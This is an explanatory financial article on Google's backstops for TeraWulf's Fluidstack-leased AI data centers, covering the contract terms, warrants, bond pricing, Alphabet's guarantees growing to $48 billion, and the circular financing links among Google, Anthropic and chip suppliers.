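# TeraWulf's Google-backed data center deals and the financing of frontier AI computing

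## Before August 2025: why a bitcoin miner's data center needed a guarantor

In August 2025 Google agreed to cover part of the rent on two data center buildings in western New York if the tenant, a young cloud company called Fluidstack, failed to pay. The landlord was TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had begun to build data centers for artificial intelligence. Under this kind of promise, called a backstop, a stronger company agrees to pay a tenant's lease or take it over if the tenant defaults. In return Google received warrants, which are rights to buy TeraWulf's shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each. With the backstop TeraWulf could borrow billions of dollars for the buildings, though Google neither owns the buildings nor lists the debt as its own. More backstops followed, and by September 2026 those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, totaled $48.0 billion.

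Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft that run cloud computing at the largest scale, ordinarily build or rent their data centers. Google did neither in its deals with TeraWulf. This was because of what each company had and lacked in the summer of 2025, and how lenders decide how much to lend against a building.

### The companies

TeraWulf had access to electricity at its Lake Mariner campus, on the shore of Lake Ontario in Barker, New York, next to a closed coal-fired power station. The company has mined bitcoin there since March 2022, according to its 2024 annual report (*Form 10-K*). Two 345-kilovolt transmission lines serve the campus, and by August 2025 TeraWulf had approval to draw 500 megawatts (MW) from the grid, with a request pending for 750. It had signed its first AI tenant, Core42, part of the Emirati group G42, in December 2024, so contractors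 were already building data centers there.

The company lacked money. TeraWulf (2025) reported revenue of $47.6 million for the second quarter, a net loss of $18.4 million, about $500 million of debt and $90.0 million in cash. Its balance sheet also shows $90.0 million of deferred rent, which a tenant had paid in advance, so mining had contributed little to that cash. Mining was also becoming less profitable. The bitcoin reward halved in April 2024, as it does about every four years, and TeraWulf's power cost per coin roughly doubled within a year, from $22,954 to $45,555.

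Fluidstack was smaller still. It is a neocloud, a young cloud company that rents out or operates computing mainly for AI, and it started at Oxford University in 2017. Its revenue grew from $1.8 million in 2022 to $66.2 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026). The British company, Fluidstack Ltd, had £52.3 million in the bank at the end of 2024, according to the company-data service Endole. Under the new leases, Fluidstack would owe TeraWulf about $370 million a year, between five and six times its 2024 revenue. The tenant on the leases was a US subsidiary, Fluidstack USA I Inc.

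On TeraWulf's *WULF Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Patrick Fleury, the company's finance chief, described Google as an AA+ company, one step below the top of the rating scale, with only some $30 billion of debt. Google was also looking in 2025 for other cloud companies to host its TPU, the AI processor it designs as an alternative to Nvidia's. The Information's *Google Ramps Up AI Chip Competition with Nvidia* reported that Google had approached small providers that mostly rented out Nvidia chips, and that Fluidstack had agreed to host TPUs in a New York data center. Better-known neoclouds were less willing. According to The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs*, talks with CoreWeave and Crusoe largely failed to progress, and an executive at Nebius said that 99 percent of the demand his firm saw was for Nvidia's processors. That left Google with Fluidstack, a newcomer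 whose thin credit became partly Google's problem.

In August 2025 none of the three companies named the AI lab that would use the buildings. In November Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced a $50 billion investment in data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. It did not disclose the exact locations, but Fortune (2025) noted that TeraWulf had Google-backed projects with Fluidstack in the same two states. *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists Anthropic as the likely user of the Fluidstack buildings, running TPUs owned by another company, AI XPV Platform. If Epoch is right, the rent ultimately depends on Anthropic's business, although Anthropic is not a party to the leases.

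### Borrowing against a lease

A developer in TeraWulf's position sets up a subsidiary to hold the data center, collect the rent and borrow the money to pay for the building. Lenders expect this borrowing, called project debt, to be repaid from the rent, and they take the building, the lease and the rent account as security. If the rent stops, they may have little claim on the parent company, so before lending they study the tenant at least as closely as the landlord.

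In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's describes how its analysts assessed WULF Compute, the TeraWulf subsidiary that later borrowed the money. They looked at how predictable the contracted rent was, how much of it came from one tenant, construction risks, and experience in the sector. They also looked at the safeguards for lenders, which included a lockbox (an arrangement that directs the rent into a controlled account and fixes the order in which money leaves it), a reserve for debt payments, and limits on further borrowing.

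Agencies such as Moody's give borrowers credit ratings. Ratings from AAA down to BBB- are investment grade, meaning the agencies judge the borrower fairly safe. Lower ratings are called high yield, or junk. Borrowers with these ratings pay more interest, and many cautious investors will not lend to them at all. Bloomberg Law's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025) reports that the agencies were considering ratings between BB and CCC for TeraWulf's planned debt, all of them junk, even after taking Google's support into account.

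Two identical buildings can therefore support very different amounts of debt. KBRA, another rating agency, says that similar AI computing assets may have different credit profiles depending on whether repayment relies on the project's own cash flow, on the lease and the residual value of the assets, or on the obligation of a lessee or a support provider. Google's backstop made repayment of Lake Mariner's debt rely more on a support provider's obligation.

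### The first two buildings in numbers

The August announcement, in TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), contains most of the information needed to reconstruct what the lenders were considering. The two buildings, CB-3 and CB-4, were to provide a little over 200 MW of critical IT load, the power available to the computers themselves, and about 250 MW gross, which includes cooling and losses. TeraWulf put the cost at $8–10 million per MW of critical IT load, or roughly $1.6–2.0 billion for the pair.

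Fluidstack committed to about $3.7 billion of rent over ten years, an average of $370 million a year. It also pays for the electricity, so TeraWulf expected to keep 85 percent of the rent as operating income. That would leave an average of about $315 million a year to pay interest and repay the loan, with the remainder going to the owners. The rent starts below its average because it rises each year by a percentage that TeraWulf keeps confidential. If the increase were 3 percent, the first year's rent would be about $323 million.

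At $315 million a year, the buildings earn back their cost in five to six and a half years, which makes this a very good project on paper. But the payback period alone doesn't determine how much of that cost a lender will advance.

A lender with few doubts about the lease might accept income only slightly above the debt payments. KBRA gave an investment-grade rating of BBB to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan project whose income averaged only 1.14 times its debt payments, citing lease terms that favored the landlord and a parent company's guarantee of completion. At that ratio, $315 million of income supports debt payments of $276 million a year. Over ten years at 6 percent interest, those payments would repay a loan of about $2.0 billion, the whole cost of the buildings even at the top of TeraWulf's range.

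A lender who doubts the tenant might require income of twice the debt payments and charge 12 percent interest. On those terms, the same $315 million supports a loan of only $0.9 billion. (The two interest rates and the ratio of two are illustrative assumptions; nobody published a loan offer on the leases without Google's backing.) TeraWulf, which had $90 million in cash, would have had to find the other $0.7–1.1 billion itself. It could have sold new shares, diluting its existing shareholders.

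The company's managers were fairly open about this constraint. Nazar Khan, the chief technology officer, said on the earnings call that TeraWulf's target of 150–200 MW of new capacity a year reflected both the power it had available and what it thought it could finance efficiently. Before Google's involvement became public, analysts understood that TeraWulf would borrow about 70 percent of the value of its projects. For these two buildings, that would have left $0.5–0.6 billion to raise, if value equals cost. Fleury told analysts that all such targets no longer applied. According to Paul Prager, the chief executive, the negotiations took three to four months and included Google almost from the start, because a signed lease is of little use to a developer that cannot finance the building.

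### If the tenant stops paying in year three

Suppose the subsidiary borrows $1.8 billion at 8 percent, repayable in ten equal annual installments of $268 million. Fluidstack pays for two years and then becomes insolvent. The subsidiary still owes $1.54 billion, because the early installments go largely to interest.

The reserve account covers some of the payments for a while. According to the risk factors in TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) of October 14, US law does not allow a landlord to evict a tenant solely because of a bankruptcy. The court may also let the tenant reject the lease. Eight years of rent, nearly $3.0 billion, would remain under the contract, but a statute caps the landlord's claim for future rent, possibly at far less than the tenant owes. TeraWulf would probably not collect even the capped amount in full.

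The lenders' recovery would then depend on finding another tenant. The new tenant would have to pay about 87 percent of the old rent to cover the installments and the site's running costs. At 60 percent, about $167 million a year would be left after running costs to meet installments of $268 million.

Fluidstack would be most likely to fail if its own customers stopped paying, and a slump in AI computing severe enough to cause that would also reduce what anyone else would offer for the building. The lenders might lose only a few months' rent if Fluidstack failed while demand for buildings with power was as strong as in 2025, when Prager described demand since early May as almost urgent. A slump would affect a promise from Google much less, if at all, because most of Google's income comes from other businesses.

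Google's backstop was for $1.8 billion, in the middle of the range for the cost of the buildings and more than the $1.54 billion outstanding in the example. TeraWulf described it as support for the project's debt, which fits its size. Fleury described it as roughly half the payments over the lease, or about six years' worth, but it equals 4.9 years of average rent, or 5.7 years of the operating income from which the lenders are paid. The amount declines over the ten years, and Google owes nothing under the backstop until TeraWulf hands over the building, so the lenders bore the risk of late or failed construction.

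### Owning, leasing or guaranteeing

Google could have secured the same 200 MW in other ways. The table sets out the differences, with the figures for CB-3 and CB-4.

| | Build and own | Lease directly | Guarantee another company's lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash needed now | $1.6–2.0 billion, before opening | Little until handover, then about $370 million a year | None unless the tenant defaults |
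| Accounting | The building is an asset, and its cost counts as capital spending | A lease liability and a matching asset once the lease begins | A small estimated value on the balance sheet; the maximum exposure in the notes |
| Control | Full | Use of the building for the term | None while the tenant pays; a right to take over the lease if it defaults |
| Speed | Depends on finding land and a grid connection | As fast as the landlord can build | As fast as the landlord can borrow and build |

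Speed is a good reason to prefer TeraWulf's site to an empty field, but it does not explain why Google guaranteed Fluidstack's lease, because Google would have saved most of the same time by renting the buildings itself. TeraWulf told analysts that it typically delivers a building within a year of signing, and the first one, CB-3, met that schedule. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing for CB-3 to June 2025, two months before the leases, and the start of operations to May 2026.

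Cost better explains why Google became a guarantor rather than the tenant. As the tenant, it would have owed the full $3.7 billion whether or not it needed the space, whereas a guarantor pays only if Fluidstack fails. Prager made the same argument on the call when he said that the backstop's expected cost to Google was lower than its guaranteed value. Assuming an arbitrary one-in-ten chance that Google would have to pay the whole $1.8 billion, the expected cost would be $180 million, before subtracting the value of its warrants.

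Google gives up control of the building to Fluidstack, which decides who uses it as long as it pays. That may have been a small sacrifice, since Google's aim was to get TPUs to a customer, and Prager thought Google would probably add the buildings to its own data centers if Fluidstack failed. The building is also the cheaper part of such a project. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the two sites at about $8.0 billion once they are full of chips, and TeraWulf's construction accounts for no more than about a quarter of that.

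## August to December 2025: what Google promised and how lenders priced it

Google made its promise in a separate recognition agreement for each building, which sets out what Google must do if the tenant defaults. The parties to TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) are Google, the tenant Fluidstack, and the landlord Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary. Its terms are more complicated than a promise to pay $1.8 billion.

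### What happens when Fluidstack defaults

Google's obligation begins if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent. Google can choose to prevent a payment default by paying on Fluidstack's behalf. It has 15 days after Akela notifies it of a missed payment to say that it will pay, and 30 days from the invoice to make the payment.

If Fluidstack defaults, Google has 30 days to verify the default and choose what to do. It can take over the lease, paying the arrears and then the rent as it falls due, or it can pay a termination fee and let Akela end the lease.

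Google can choose the fee only if the default comes after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment installed in the building can draw less than half of a baseline level of power. Otherwise it has to take over the lease. If Google stays silent, the contract treats it as having chosen the fee if that option is available, and the takeover if not.

The equipment rule makes commercial sense. A building full of working processors has a user who will probably keep paying someone for the space. If the building were half empty, Google would owe the full rent and have to fill the empty half itself.

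Google can postpone the choice if Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent. To do so, Google pays the arrears and any further rent that Fluidstack misses, while Akela pursues Fluidstack for the money and passes on what it recovers. If Fluidstack catches up, the lease continues. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent, or Google stops paying or decides to end the arrangement, the 30 days start running again and Google has to choose. Google cannot use the delay to reach the sixth anniversary and then pay the fee, because the relevant date is that of the default.

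Lenders may have to wait 90 days after the default notice for the fee. After Google's 30 days, Akela has 45 days to send a termination notice and an invoice, and Google then has 15 days to pay. Akela could shorten the wait by sending the invoice at once. Google pays into an account named in a separate agreement with the lenders.

The promise also has gaps. If Akela ends the lease over a breach other than unpaid rent or insolvency, Google can choose whether to take over the lease, and the backstop lapses if it declines. So Akela has good reason to be patient with a tenant that pays but breaks other rules. Google can also cancel the agreement if Akela made a false statement in it that seriously harms Google and doesn't fix the problem within ten business days.

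### Why $1.8 billion is not the whole story

TeraWulf left some important terms out of the public copy. It blanked out the baseline power figure and the schedule of termination fees, which sets the most Google would pay at each date. It also omitted the contract under which Google would replace Fluidstack as tenant. That contract gives Google a right to end the lease early.

The $1.8 billion is presumably the highest fee on the missing schedule for the first two buildings. But it caps Google's liability only if Google pays the fee. If Google takes over the lease instead, it owes whatever a tenant owes. If Fluidstack failed after two years, as in the earlier example, nearly $3.0 billion of rent would remain. If the buildings were more than half equipped, Google would have to become the tenant and take on that rent, though it would also get the use of the buildings.

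How much of the $3.0 billion Google would have to pay depends on its early termination right. If leaving costs about as much as the termination fee, $1.8 billion is a fair measure of Google's exposure. If Google can leave only near the end of the lease, its exposure is much larger. If it can leave early and cheaply, the lenders have less protection than the announcement suggested. The lenders presumably saw the full terms before they bought the debt, but the public copy isn't enough to tell which case applies.

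### What Google gets if it has to step in

On paying the fee, Google receives a share of Akela:

Google's share = fee paid ÷ total cost of developing the project

The cost includes land preparation, the building, its equipment and financing. Suppose a project cost $1.8 billion and has the ten-year, 8 percent loan from the earlier example, and Fluidstack fails just after the sixth installment. About $0.89 billion of the loan is still outstanding. If the fee at that date is $0.9 billion, Google's payment clears the loan. Google then owns half of Akela, which has an empty data center, and TeraWulf keeps the other half.

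If the data center is still worth what it cost, Google's half is worth the $0.9 billion it paid. If a slump has cut its value to $0.6 billion, Google's half is worth $0.3 billion and Google has lost $0.6 billion. The lenders are repaid in both cases.

If Google takes over the lease instead, it gets control of the space, and Fluidstack's customers may have to leave. Google must offer a transition period only to customers whose contracts with Fluidstack require at least 200 MW. They could stay for 12 months, or for the rest of the initial term if that is shorter, at a commercially reasonable rent. CB-3 and CB-4 together have little more than 200 MW, so a customer would need most of the space to qualify.

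If the user is Anthropic, as Epoch AI thinks, Anthropic could pay all its bills and still have to move out within a year because Fluidstack failed. Google might well prefer to keep a paying customer, but it has no duty to keep one after the transition period.

Other companies may also have a claim on the space. TeraWulf says Akela signed two more recognition agreements on the same day, with unnamed providers of property for the buildings. These providers can also remedy a default and, in some circumstances, take over the leases. TeraWulf doesn't explain in its summary how their rights rank against Google's.

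### The warrants

TeraWulf also paid Google for the promise, and Google keeps the payment even if Fluidstack never defaults. On August 13 TeraWulf issued Google warrants for 41.0 million shares at one cent each. Within days Fluidstack agreed to lease a third building (CB-5), Google raised its backstop to $3.2 billion, and TeraWulf issued Google warrants for another 32.5 million shares. The two sets of warrants represent about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's lawyers, Paul, Weiss.

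TeraWulf's shares closed at $9.38 on August 18, according to *Terawulf Upsizes Convertible Notes to $850M at 1% Coupon amid HPC Expansion* (The Energy Mag, 2025). At that price, the 73.5 million warrants were worth about $690 million, or 22 percent of the amount guaranteed. The price already included investors' reaction to Google's support because it came after the first announcement. On November 6, 2026, the shares opened at $11.37, according to *TeraWulf (NASDAQ:WULF) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.15 EPS* (Bannon, 2026). The warrants were then worth about $836 million, or 26 percent of the amount guaranteed.

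The fee looks generous. Even if Google recovered nothing after a default, $690 million would cover its expected loss as long as the chance of paying the full $3.2 billion was below about 22 percent. In practice, Google would recover something, since it would get either the use of the buildings or a share of them.

The warrants' value is uncertain, though. Over the year to November 2026 the share price ranged from $9.51 to $29.84, which would make them worth between $0.7 billion and $2.2 billion. They would also lose value in the kind of slump that might bankrupt Fluidstack. Google can reduce this risk by selling the warrants once they become exercisable, subject to the lenders' rights. They become exercisable when a building is handed over, or at an agreed deadline if construction runs late. They expire in August 2030, while the leases run for ten years from handover, so Google will have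 collected its payment well before its promise ends.

The warrants also protect Google against some dilution. If holders of TeraWulf's convertible notes exchange that debt for shares, the number of shares Google can buy rises in proportion. The $850 million of notes that TeraWulf sold that August convert at about $12.43 a share, which would create about 68 million shares. Google's original 41.0 million warrants would then cover about 47.4 million shares, and the other shareholders would bear the dilution.

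TeraWulf's reported profit is a poor guide to how its data centers are doing, because the company records the warrants as a liability, which grows when its share price rises. According to TeraWulf (2026), this liability grew from $845 million at the end of 2025 to $1.82 billion at the end of June 2026, adding $972 million to the company's loss for the half-year. The shares then fell, and EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports a gain of about $728 million on the warrants in the third quarter, more than the company's net income of $710 million.

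### The October bond

In October 2025 TeraWulf's subsidiary WULF Compute, which owns Akela, borrowed $3.2 billion by selling five-year bonds at 7.75 percent interest, or $248 million a year. The collateral, according to TeraWulf (2025), includes nearly all of the subsidiary's assets, a Fluidstack lockbox account and, until the buildings are complete, Google's warrants.

Investors ordered far more bonds than were for sale. Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported orders above $10 billion on the day of pricing, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Miner Evokes ‘Barbarians at the Gate’ With Huge Junk Deal* (2025) later put them above $11 billion. The sale was the largest junk bond deal led by a single bank since the buyout of RJR Nabisco in 1989.

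Moody's rated the debt Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB, both two steps below investment grade. The ratings were this low despite Google's backing mainly because Google owes nothing on a building before its commencement date, the day TeraWulf hands it over, and TeraWulf had not yet handed over any of Fluidstack's three buildings.

Until then bondholders had to rely on TeraWulf, which guaranteed it would provide whatever money was needed to complete the buildings on time. That guarantee was worth more after the $850 million sale of convertible notes, but it still came from a company that had been losing money. The bondholders could also have seized Google's warrants, but these rights to buy TeraWulf shares would have been worth much less than in August if the company had failed to complete its main project.

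The gap lasted nearly nine months, until the lease on CB-3 began on July 13, 2026. TeraWulf said that $600 million of Google's support took effect when that building was delivered. The other $2.6 billion depended on CB-4 and CB-5. By September 30, WULF Compute had spent about $2.9 billion on its projects and had about $1 billion left to spend, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). It had therefore spent about three-quarters of the money when less than a fifth of Google's promised support was in effect.

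Construction has gone fairly well so far. Costs are about $8.9 million per megawatt of critical IT load, within the original range. In November 2026, TeraWulf expected to finish CB-4 by the end of the year and CB-5 by the end of March 2027.

Besides construction, WULF Compute's weaknesses included its heavy dependence on one tenant and bonds that mature in 2030, about six years before the leases end. WULF Compute must repay some of the debt before then, according to Moody's, but will probably need to borrow again to repay the rest.

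These bonds mature in 2030, and no building reaches its sixth anniversary before July 2032. While the bonds are outstanding, Google can therefore pay the fee instead of becoming the tenant only if a building is less than half equipped, so the early termination right that TeraWulf left out of its filing could matter more to bondholders than the fee schedule.

### Abernathy, and what later borrowers paid

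Later in 2025 TeraWulf and Fluidstack formed a joint venture to build a data center in Abernathy, Texas, with 168 MW of critical IT load. Fluidstack committed to pay $9.5 billion over 25 years, of which Google backed $1.3 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*. That is 14 percent of the contracted revenue, compared with 48 percent at Lake Mariner. But at both sites Google's backstop is about the same size as the bond sale, which suggests that Google based the amount on how much each project needed to borrow.

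The venture borrowed $1.3 billion in December at 7.25 percent, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) called this junk debt too.

In July 2026 TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1 percent stake for about $530 million, about $106 million more than its book value at the end of June. Prager, the chief executive, said TeraWulf wanted to put its capital into larger projects where it had more control.

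The table compares the two bonds with bonds for similar projects. Cipher is another bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centers and leased space to Fluidstack. Hut 8, also a bitcoin miner, was building a 245 MW data center in Louisiana to lease to Fluidstack with Google's backing. Their figures come from Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025) and The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192% for Fluidstack-Backed AI Data* (2026).

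| Project | Date | Amount | Interest rate | Rating | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (TeraWulf) | October 2025 | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Ba2 / BB | 2030 |
| Barber Lake (Cipher) | November 2025 | $1.4 billion | 7.125% | BB- | 2030 |
| Abernathy (TeraWulf and Fluidstack) | December 2025 | $1.3 billion | 7.25% | Junk | 2030 |
| River Bend (Hut 8) | April 2026 | $3.25 billion | 6.192% | BBB- | 2042 |

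TeraWulf paid a high interest rate for debt with its rating. Shortly before the sale, an investor quoted in Octus' *TeraWulf Preps to Launch $3B Debt Financing Package to Support Data Center* expected debt with this rating to pay around 6 percent. The extra 1.75 percentage points cost WULF Compute $56 million a year. Cipher paid less three weeks later, even though its rating was one step lower and Fitch cited "elevated completion risk". TeraWulf probably paid more because the structure was untested and the sale was large. Investors ordered three times the amount on offer, so it might have been able to borrow at a lower rate.

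Hut 8's bonds are harder to compare because general interest rates may have changed in the six months between the two sales. But Hut 8 was also borrowing to build, and the rating shows that bonds for an unfinished data center leased to Fluidstack do not have to be junk. One difference is that Hut 8's bonds run until 2042, which leaves much more time to repay them from the rent.

### Who loses if someone fails

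At Lake Mariner, the end user pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays Akela, and Akela repays the bondholders from the rent. If the end user fails, Fluidstack may soon fail too, and Google would then have to take over buildings that had just lost their user.

| Who fails | Before the commencement date | After the commencement date |
|---|---|---|
| The builder (TeraWulf and its subsidiaries) | Bondholders are left with an unfinished building, a claim on TeraWulf and Google's warrants. TeraWulf's shareholders may lose their investment. Google may lose its warrants but owes nothing under the backstop. Fluidstack and the end user lose the space they expected. | Bondholders can still collect rent if someone keeps the building running. TeraWulf's shareholders may lose the building to them. Google's backstop does not cover the landlord's failure. |
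| Fluidstack | TeraWulf must find another tenant and still finish the building. Bondholders bear the loss if it can't. Google owes nothing under the backstop. The end user may lose its space. | Google takes over the lease or, where allowed, pays the fee. Bondholders may face a delay. If Google pays the fee, TeraWulf loses its tenant and part of Akela. The end user may have to leave. |
| The end user | Fluidstack must find another customer before the rent begins. If it fails as a result, the losses fall on TeraWulf and the bondholders. | Fluidstack still owes the rent and takes the first loss. If it defaults, Google takes over the lease or, where allowed, pays the fee, and bears the cost of any space it cannot use or rent out. |

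## 2026: Alphabet's guarantees reach $48 billion, and the dispute over circular financing

TeraWulf was one of the first landlords to borrow with Google's backing, and many others followed. In its first disclosure of data center backstops, Alphabet reported that it could have to pay up to $6.5 billion as of September 30, 2025, including $3.2 billion for TeraWulf's three buildings at Lake Mariner. A year later the total was $48.0 billion, and Lake Mariner and Abernathy together made up less than a tenth of it.

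### The growth of the guarantees

The notional amount is the most a guarantor could have to pay. The first figure comes from Alphabet (2025), and the December and June figures come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for June 2026. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) gives the September 2026 figures from the next quarterly report.

| Date | Signed data center backstops | Power-equipment guarantees |
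|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | $6.5 billion | None listed |
| December 31, 2025 | $16.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $43.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $48.0 billion | $22.8 billion |

The signed total grew by only $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion of backstops it had not yet signed. The power-equipment guarantees carry a different risk. They help energy suppliers order equipment that takes years to arrive, for electricity that Alphabet itself plans to buy. The $98.5 billion total in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) combines these guarantees with the signed and promised backstops.

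Alphabet doesn't name the landlords or tenants, but the known deals besides TeraWulf's include Fluidstack's leases with Cipher and Hut 8. In July 2026, MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* reported that banks led by Morgan Stanley would lend $15 billion to the developer Nexus, which would lease directly to Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing the lease.

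The guarantees covered about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity in the summer of 2026, according to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. The guarantees average roughly $18 million per megawatt, about twice the figure for the first two buildings at Lake Mariner. Longer leases may explain part of the difference, since the backstops now run for up to 15 years instead of ten. Some also cover the tenant's power bill, according to Sean.

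Almost none of these guarantees had taken effect, because the buildings were unfinished. The $600 million that took effect at Lake Mariner in July was an early exception.

### What $815 million on the balance sheet implies

Alphabet accounts for the backstops as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt. It records them on its balance sheet at fair value, roughly what it would have to pay another company to take over the obligation today. At the end of June, that was $815 million, or 1.9 percent of the $43.8 billion notional amount, which appears only in the notes to the accounts. Alphabet also doesn't include the landlords' own debts on its balance sheet, because it has concluded that it doesn't direct the activities that most affect the landlords' results.

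These promises have no market price, so Alphabet estimates their value with a model. The inputs include default rates, the risk of the companies involved and Google's rights under the contracts. A much simpler version is:

Fair value = notional amount × chance of default × share of the payment lost

If Google recovers half of what it pays by using the buildings itself or subletting them, then $815 million equals $43.8 billion times the chance of default times 0.5. The implied chance of default is about 4 percent over the whole life of a guarantee. This calculation ignores discounting and the decline in exposure as tenants pay their rent. If defaults typically came after the exposure had fallen by half, the implied chance would be about 7 percent.

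Either figure seems low for a company as small as Fluidstack. But Alphabet's executives consider the risk that the end user fails, rather than Fluidstack, according to people familiar with the matter cited by 张. If the end user is Anthropic, a chance of 4 to 7 percent is more plausible, though it is still a confident forecast about a young company over up to 15 years.

The fair value also rose much faster than the notional amount. In December it was $69 million, or 0.4 percent of the notional amount. It grew by $746 million in the next six months, but Alphabet recorded a loss of only $77 million on its credit derivatives in that time. The other $669 million probably entered the accounts as Google signed new guarantees, and equals about 2.5 percent of the notional amount they added. So the newer guarantees may be riskier than the older ones, or Alphabet may have become more cautious in valuing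 them.

### When many leases depend on one lab

In a hypothetical portfolio of ten guarantees of $4.4 billion each, every guarantee has a 4 percent chance of default and a 50 percent recovery. If the defaults are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that none occurs and less than a 1 percent chance of three or more. If all ten tenants depend on the same lab, there is a 96 percent chance of no default and a 4 percent chance that all ten default together, which would cost Google $22 billion.

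The expected loss is about $0.9 billion in both cases, so readers may learn little about the worst loss from Alphabet's fair value, even if it is a reasonable estimate of the average loss.

Independence is a poor assumption because in many of the deals, according to 张, Fluidstack rents the building, fills it with TPUs and rents the computing power to Anthropic. The risk is somewhere between the two examples, and Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the $48.0 billion depends on Anthropic.

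A failure of that size would probably also reduce the share of its payments that Google could recover. If ten large data centers lost their user at once, Google might recover only 20 percent instead of half. The loss on the June guarantees would then be $35 billion, and $815 million would cover the expected loss only if the chance of such a failure were 2.3 percent or less.

Alphabet could survive such a loss. Its operations generated $84.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and much of the loss would fall due as rent over several years. At the end of June it also had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, although $80.0 billion of that was SpaceX stock that it could not yet sell freely.

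But Alphabet's investment in Anthropic may be a larger exposure to the company than the guarantees. In June, Alphabet valued its stakes in private companies at $124.3 billion, most of it in a single unnamed company. That company is almost certainly Anthropic, because *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes that quarter's record profit to gains on Anthropic and SpaceX, and SpaceX had already gone public. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose most of its investment and a major customer just as the guarantees came due.

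### The loop between Google and Anthropic

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees customers who then buy from it. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends $6 billion of it on Google's chips. Google then reports $6 billion of revenue that came from its own investment. The lab's growth may also raise the value of Google's shares in it.

Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, with its stake capped at 15 percent and no voting rights or board seat, according to Data Center Dynamics. It has since agreed to invest much more. Alphabet's June accounts include a $20.0 billion commitment, dependent on operational and financial milestones through 2030, to an unnamed private company that is probably also Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding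 for Anthropic to revenue targets. A $10 billion option to buy shares, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), may account for the difference between the two figures.

In the other direction, Anthropic rents capacity from Google Cloud. It also gets access to Google's chips through more complicated arrangements. Epoch AI lists another company as the owner of the TPUs at Lake Mariner. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, partly supports the deal. Augment had no confirmation that it had closed.

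Broadcom also finances the rent for the chips. According to Rijo, Anthropic pays this rent with $42 billion of notes, whose 9 percent interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. Each dollar of rent paid this way becomes a debt of $1.54 after five years.

Crux AI, a computing venture that Google set up with the investment firm Blackstone, is a simpler example of the loop, in which Google is an owner, a supplier and a future guarantor of the same company. Blackstone agreed to invest $5 billion and become the majority owner, according to Bloomberg's *Google, Blackstone to Create AI Cloud Firm With In-House Chips* (2026), and the venture will run Google's TPUs. Google has a minority stake. Rijo reports that Alphabet's backlog of contracted future revenue includes $16.8 billion from Crux, and Alphabet has also promised $10.0 billion of backstops for it.

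| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Google owns part of Anthropic | Documented, though the 14 percent figure dates from early 2025 |
| Google sells Anthropic cloud capacity | Documented |
| Anthropic uses TPUs at Lake Mariner | Epoch AI's assessment; neither TeraWulf nor Google has confirmed it |
| Google guarantees rent on buildings for TPUs | Documented at Lake Mariner; reported for Nexus |
| Google holds warrants in landlords | Documented in TeraWulf's filings |
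| Google part-owns, supplies and backs Crux | Documented, but Google had not yet signed the backstops in September 2026 |

Amazon, like Google, is both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

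### How worrying is the loop?

Critics argue that sales are poor evidence of demand when the supplier supports the customer. Google's cloud revenue grew 82 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.8 billion, and its backlog reached $567.7 billion in September. Some of the contracts in that backlog might not exist if Google had not helped its customers obtain money and buildings. Crux's contract is only 3 percent of the backlog, but Anthropic's share is probably larger.

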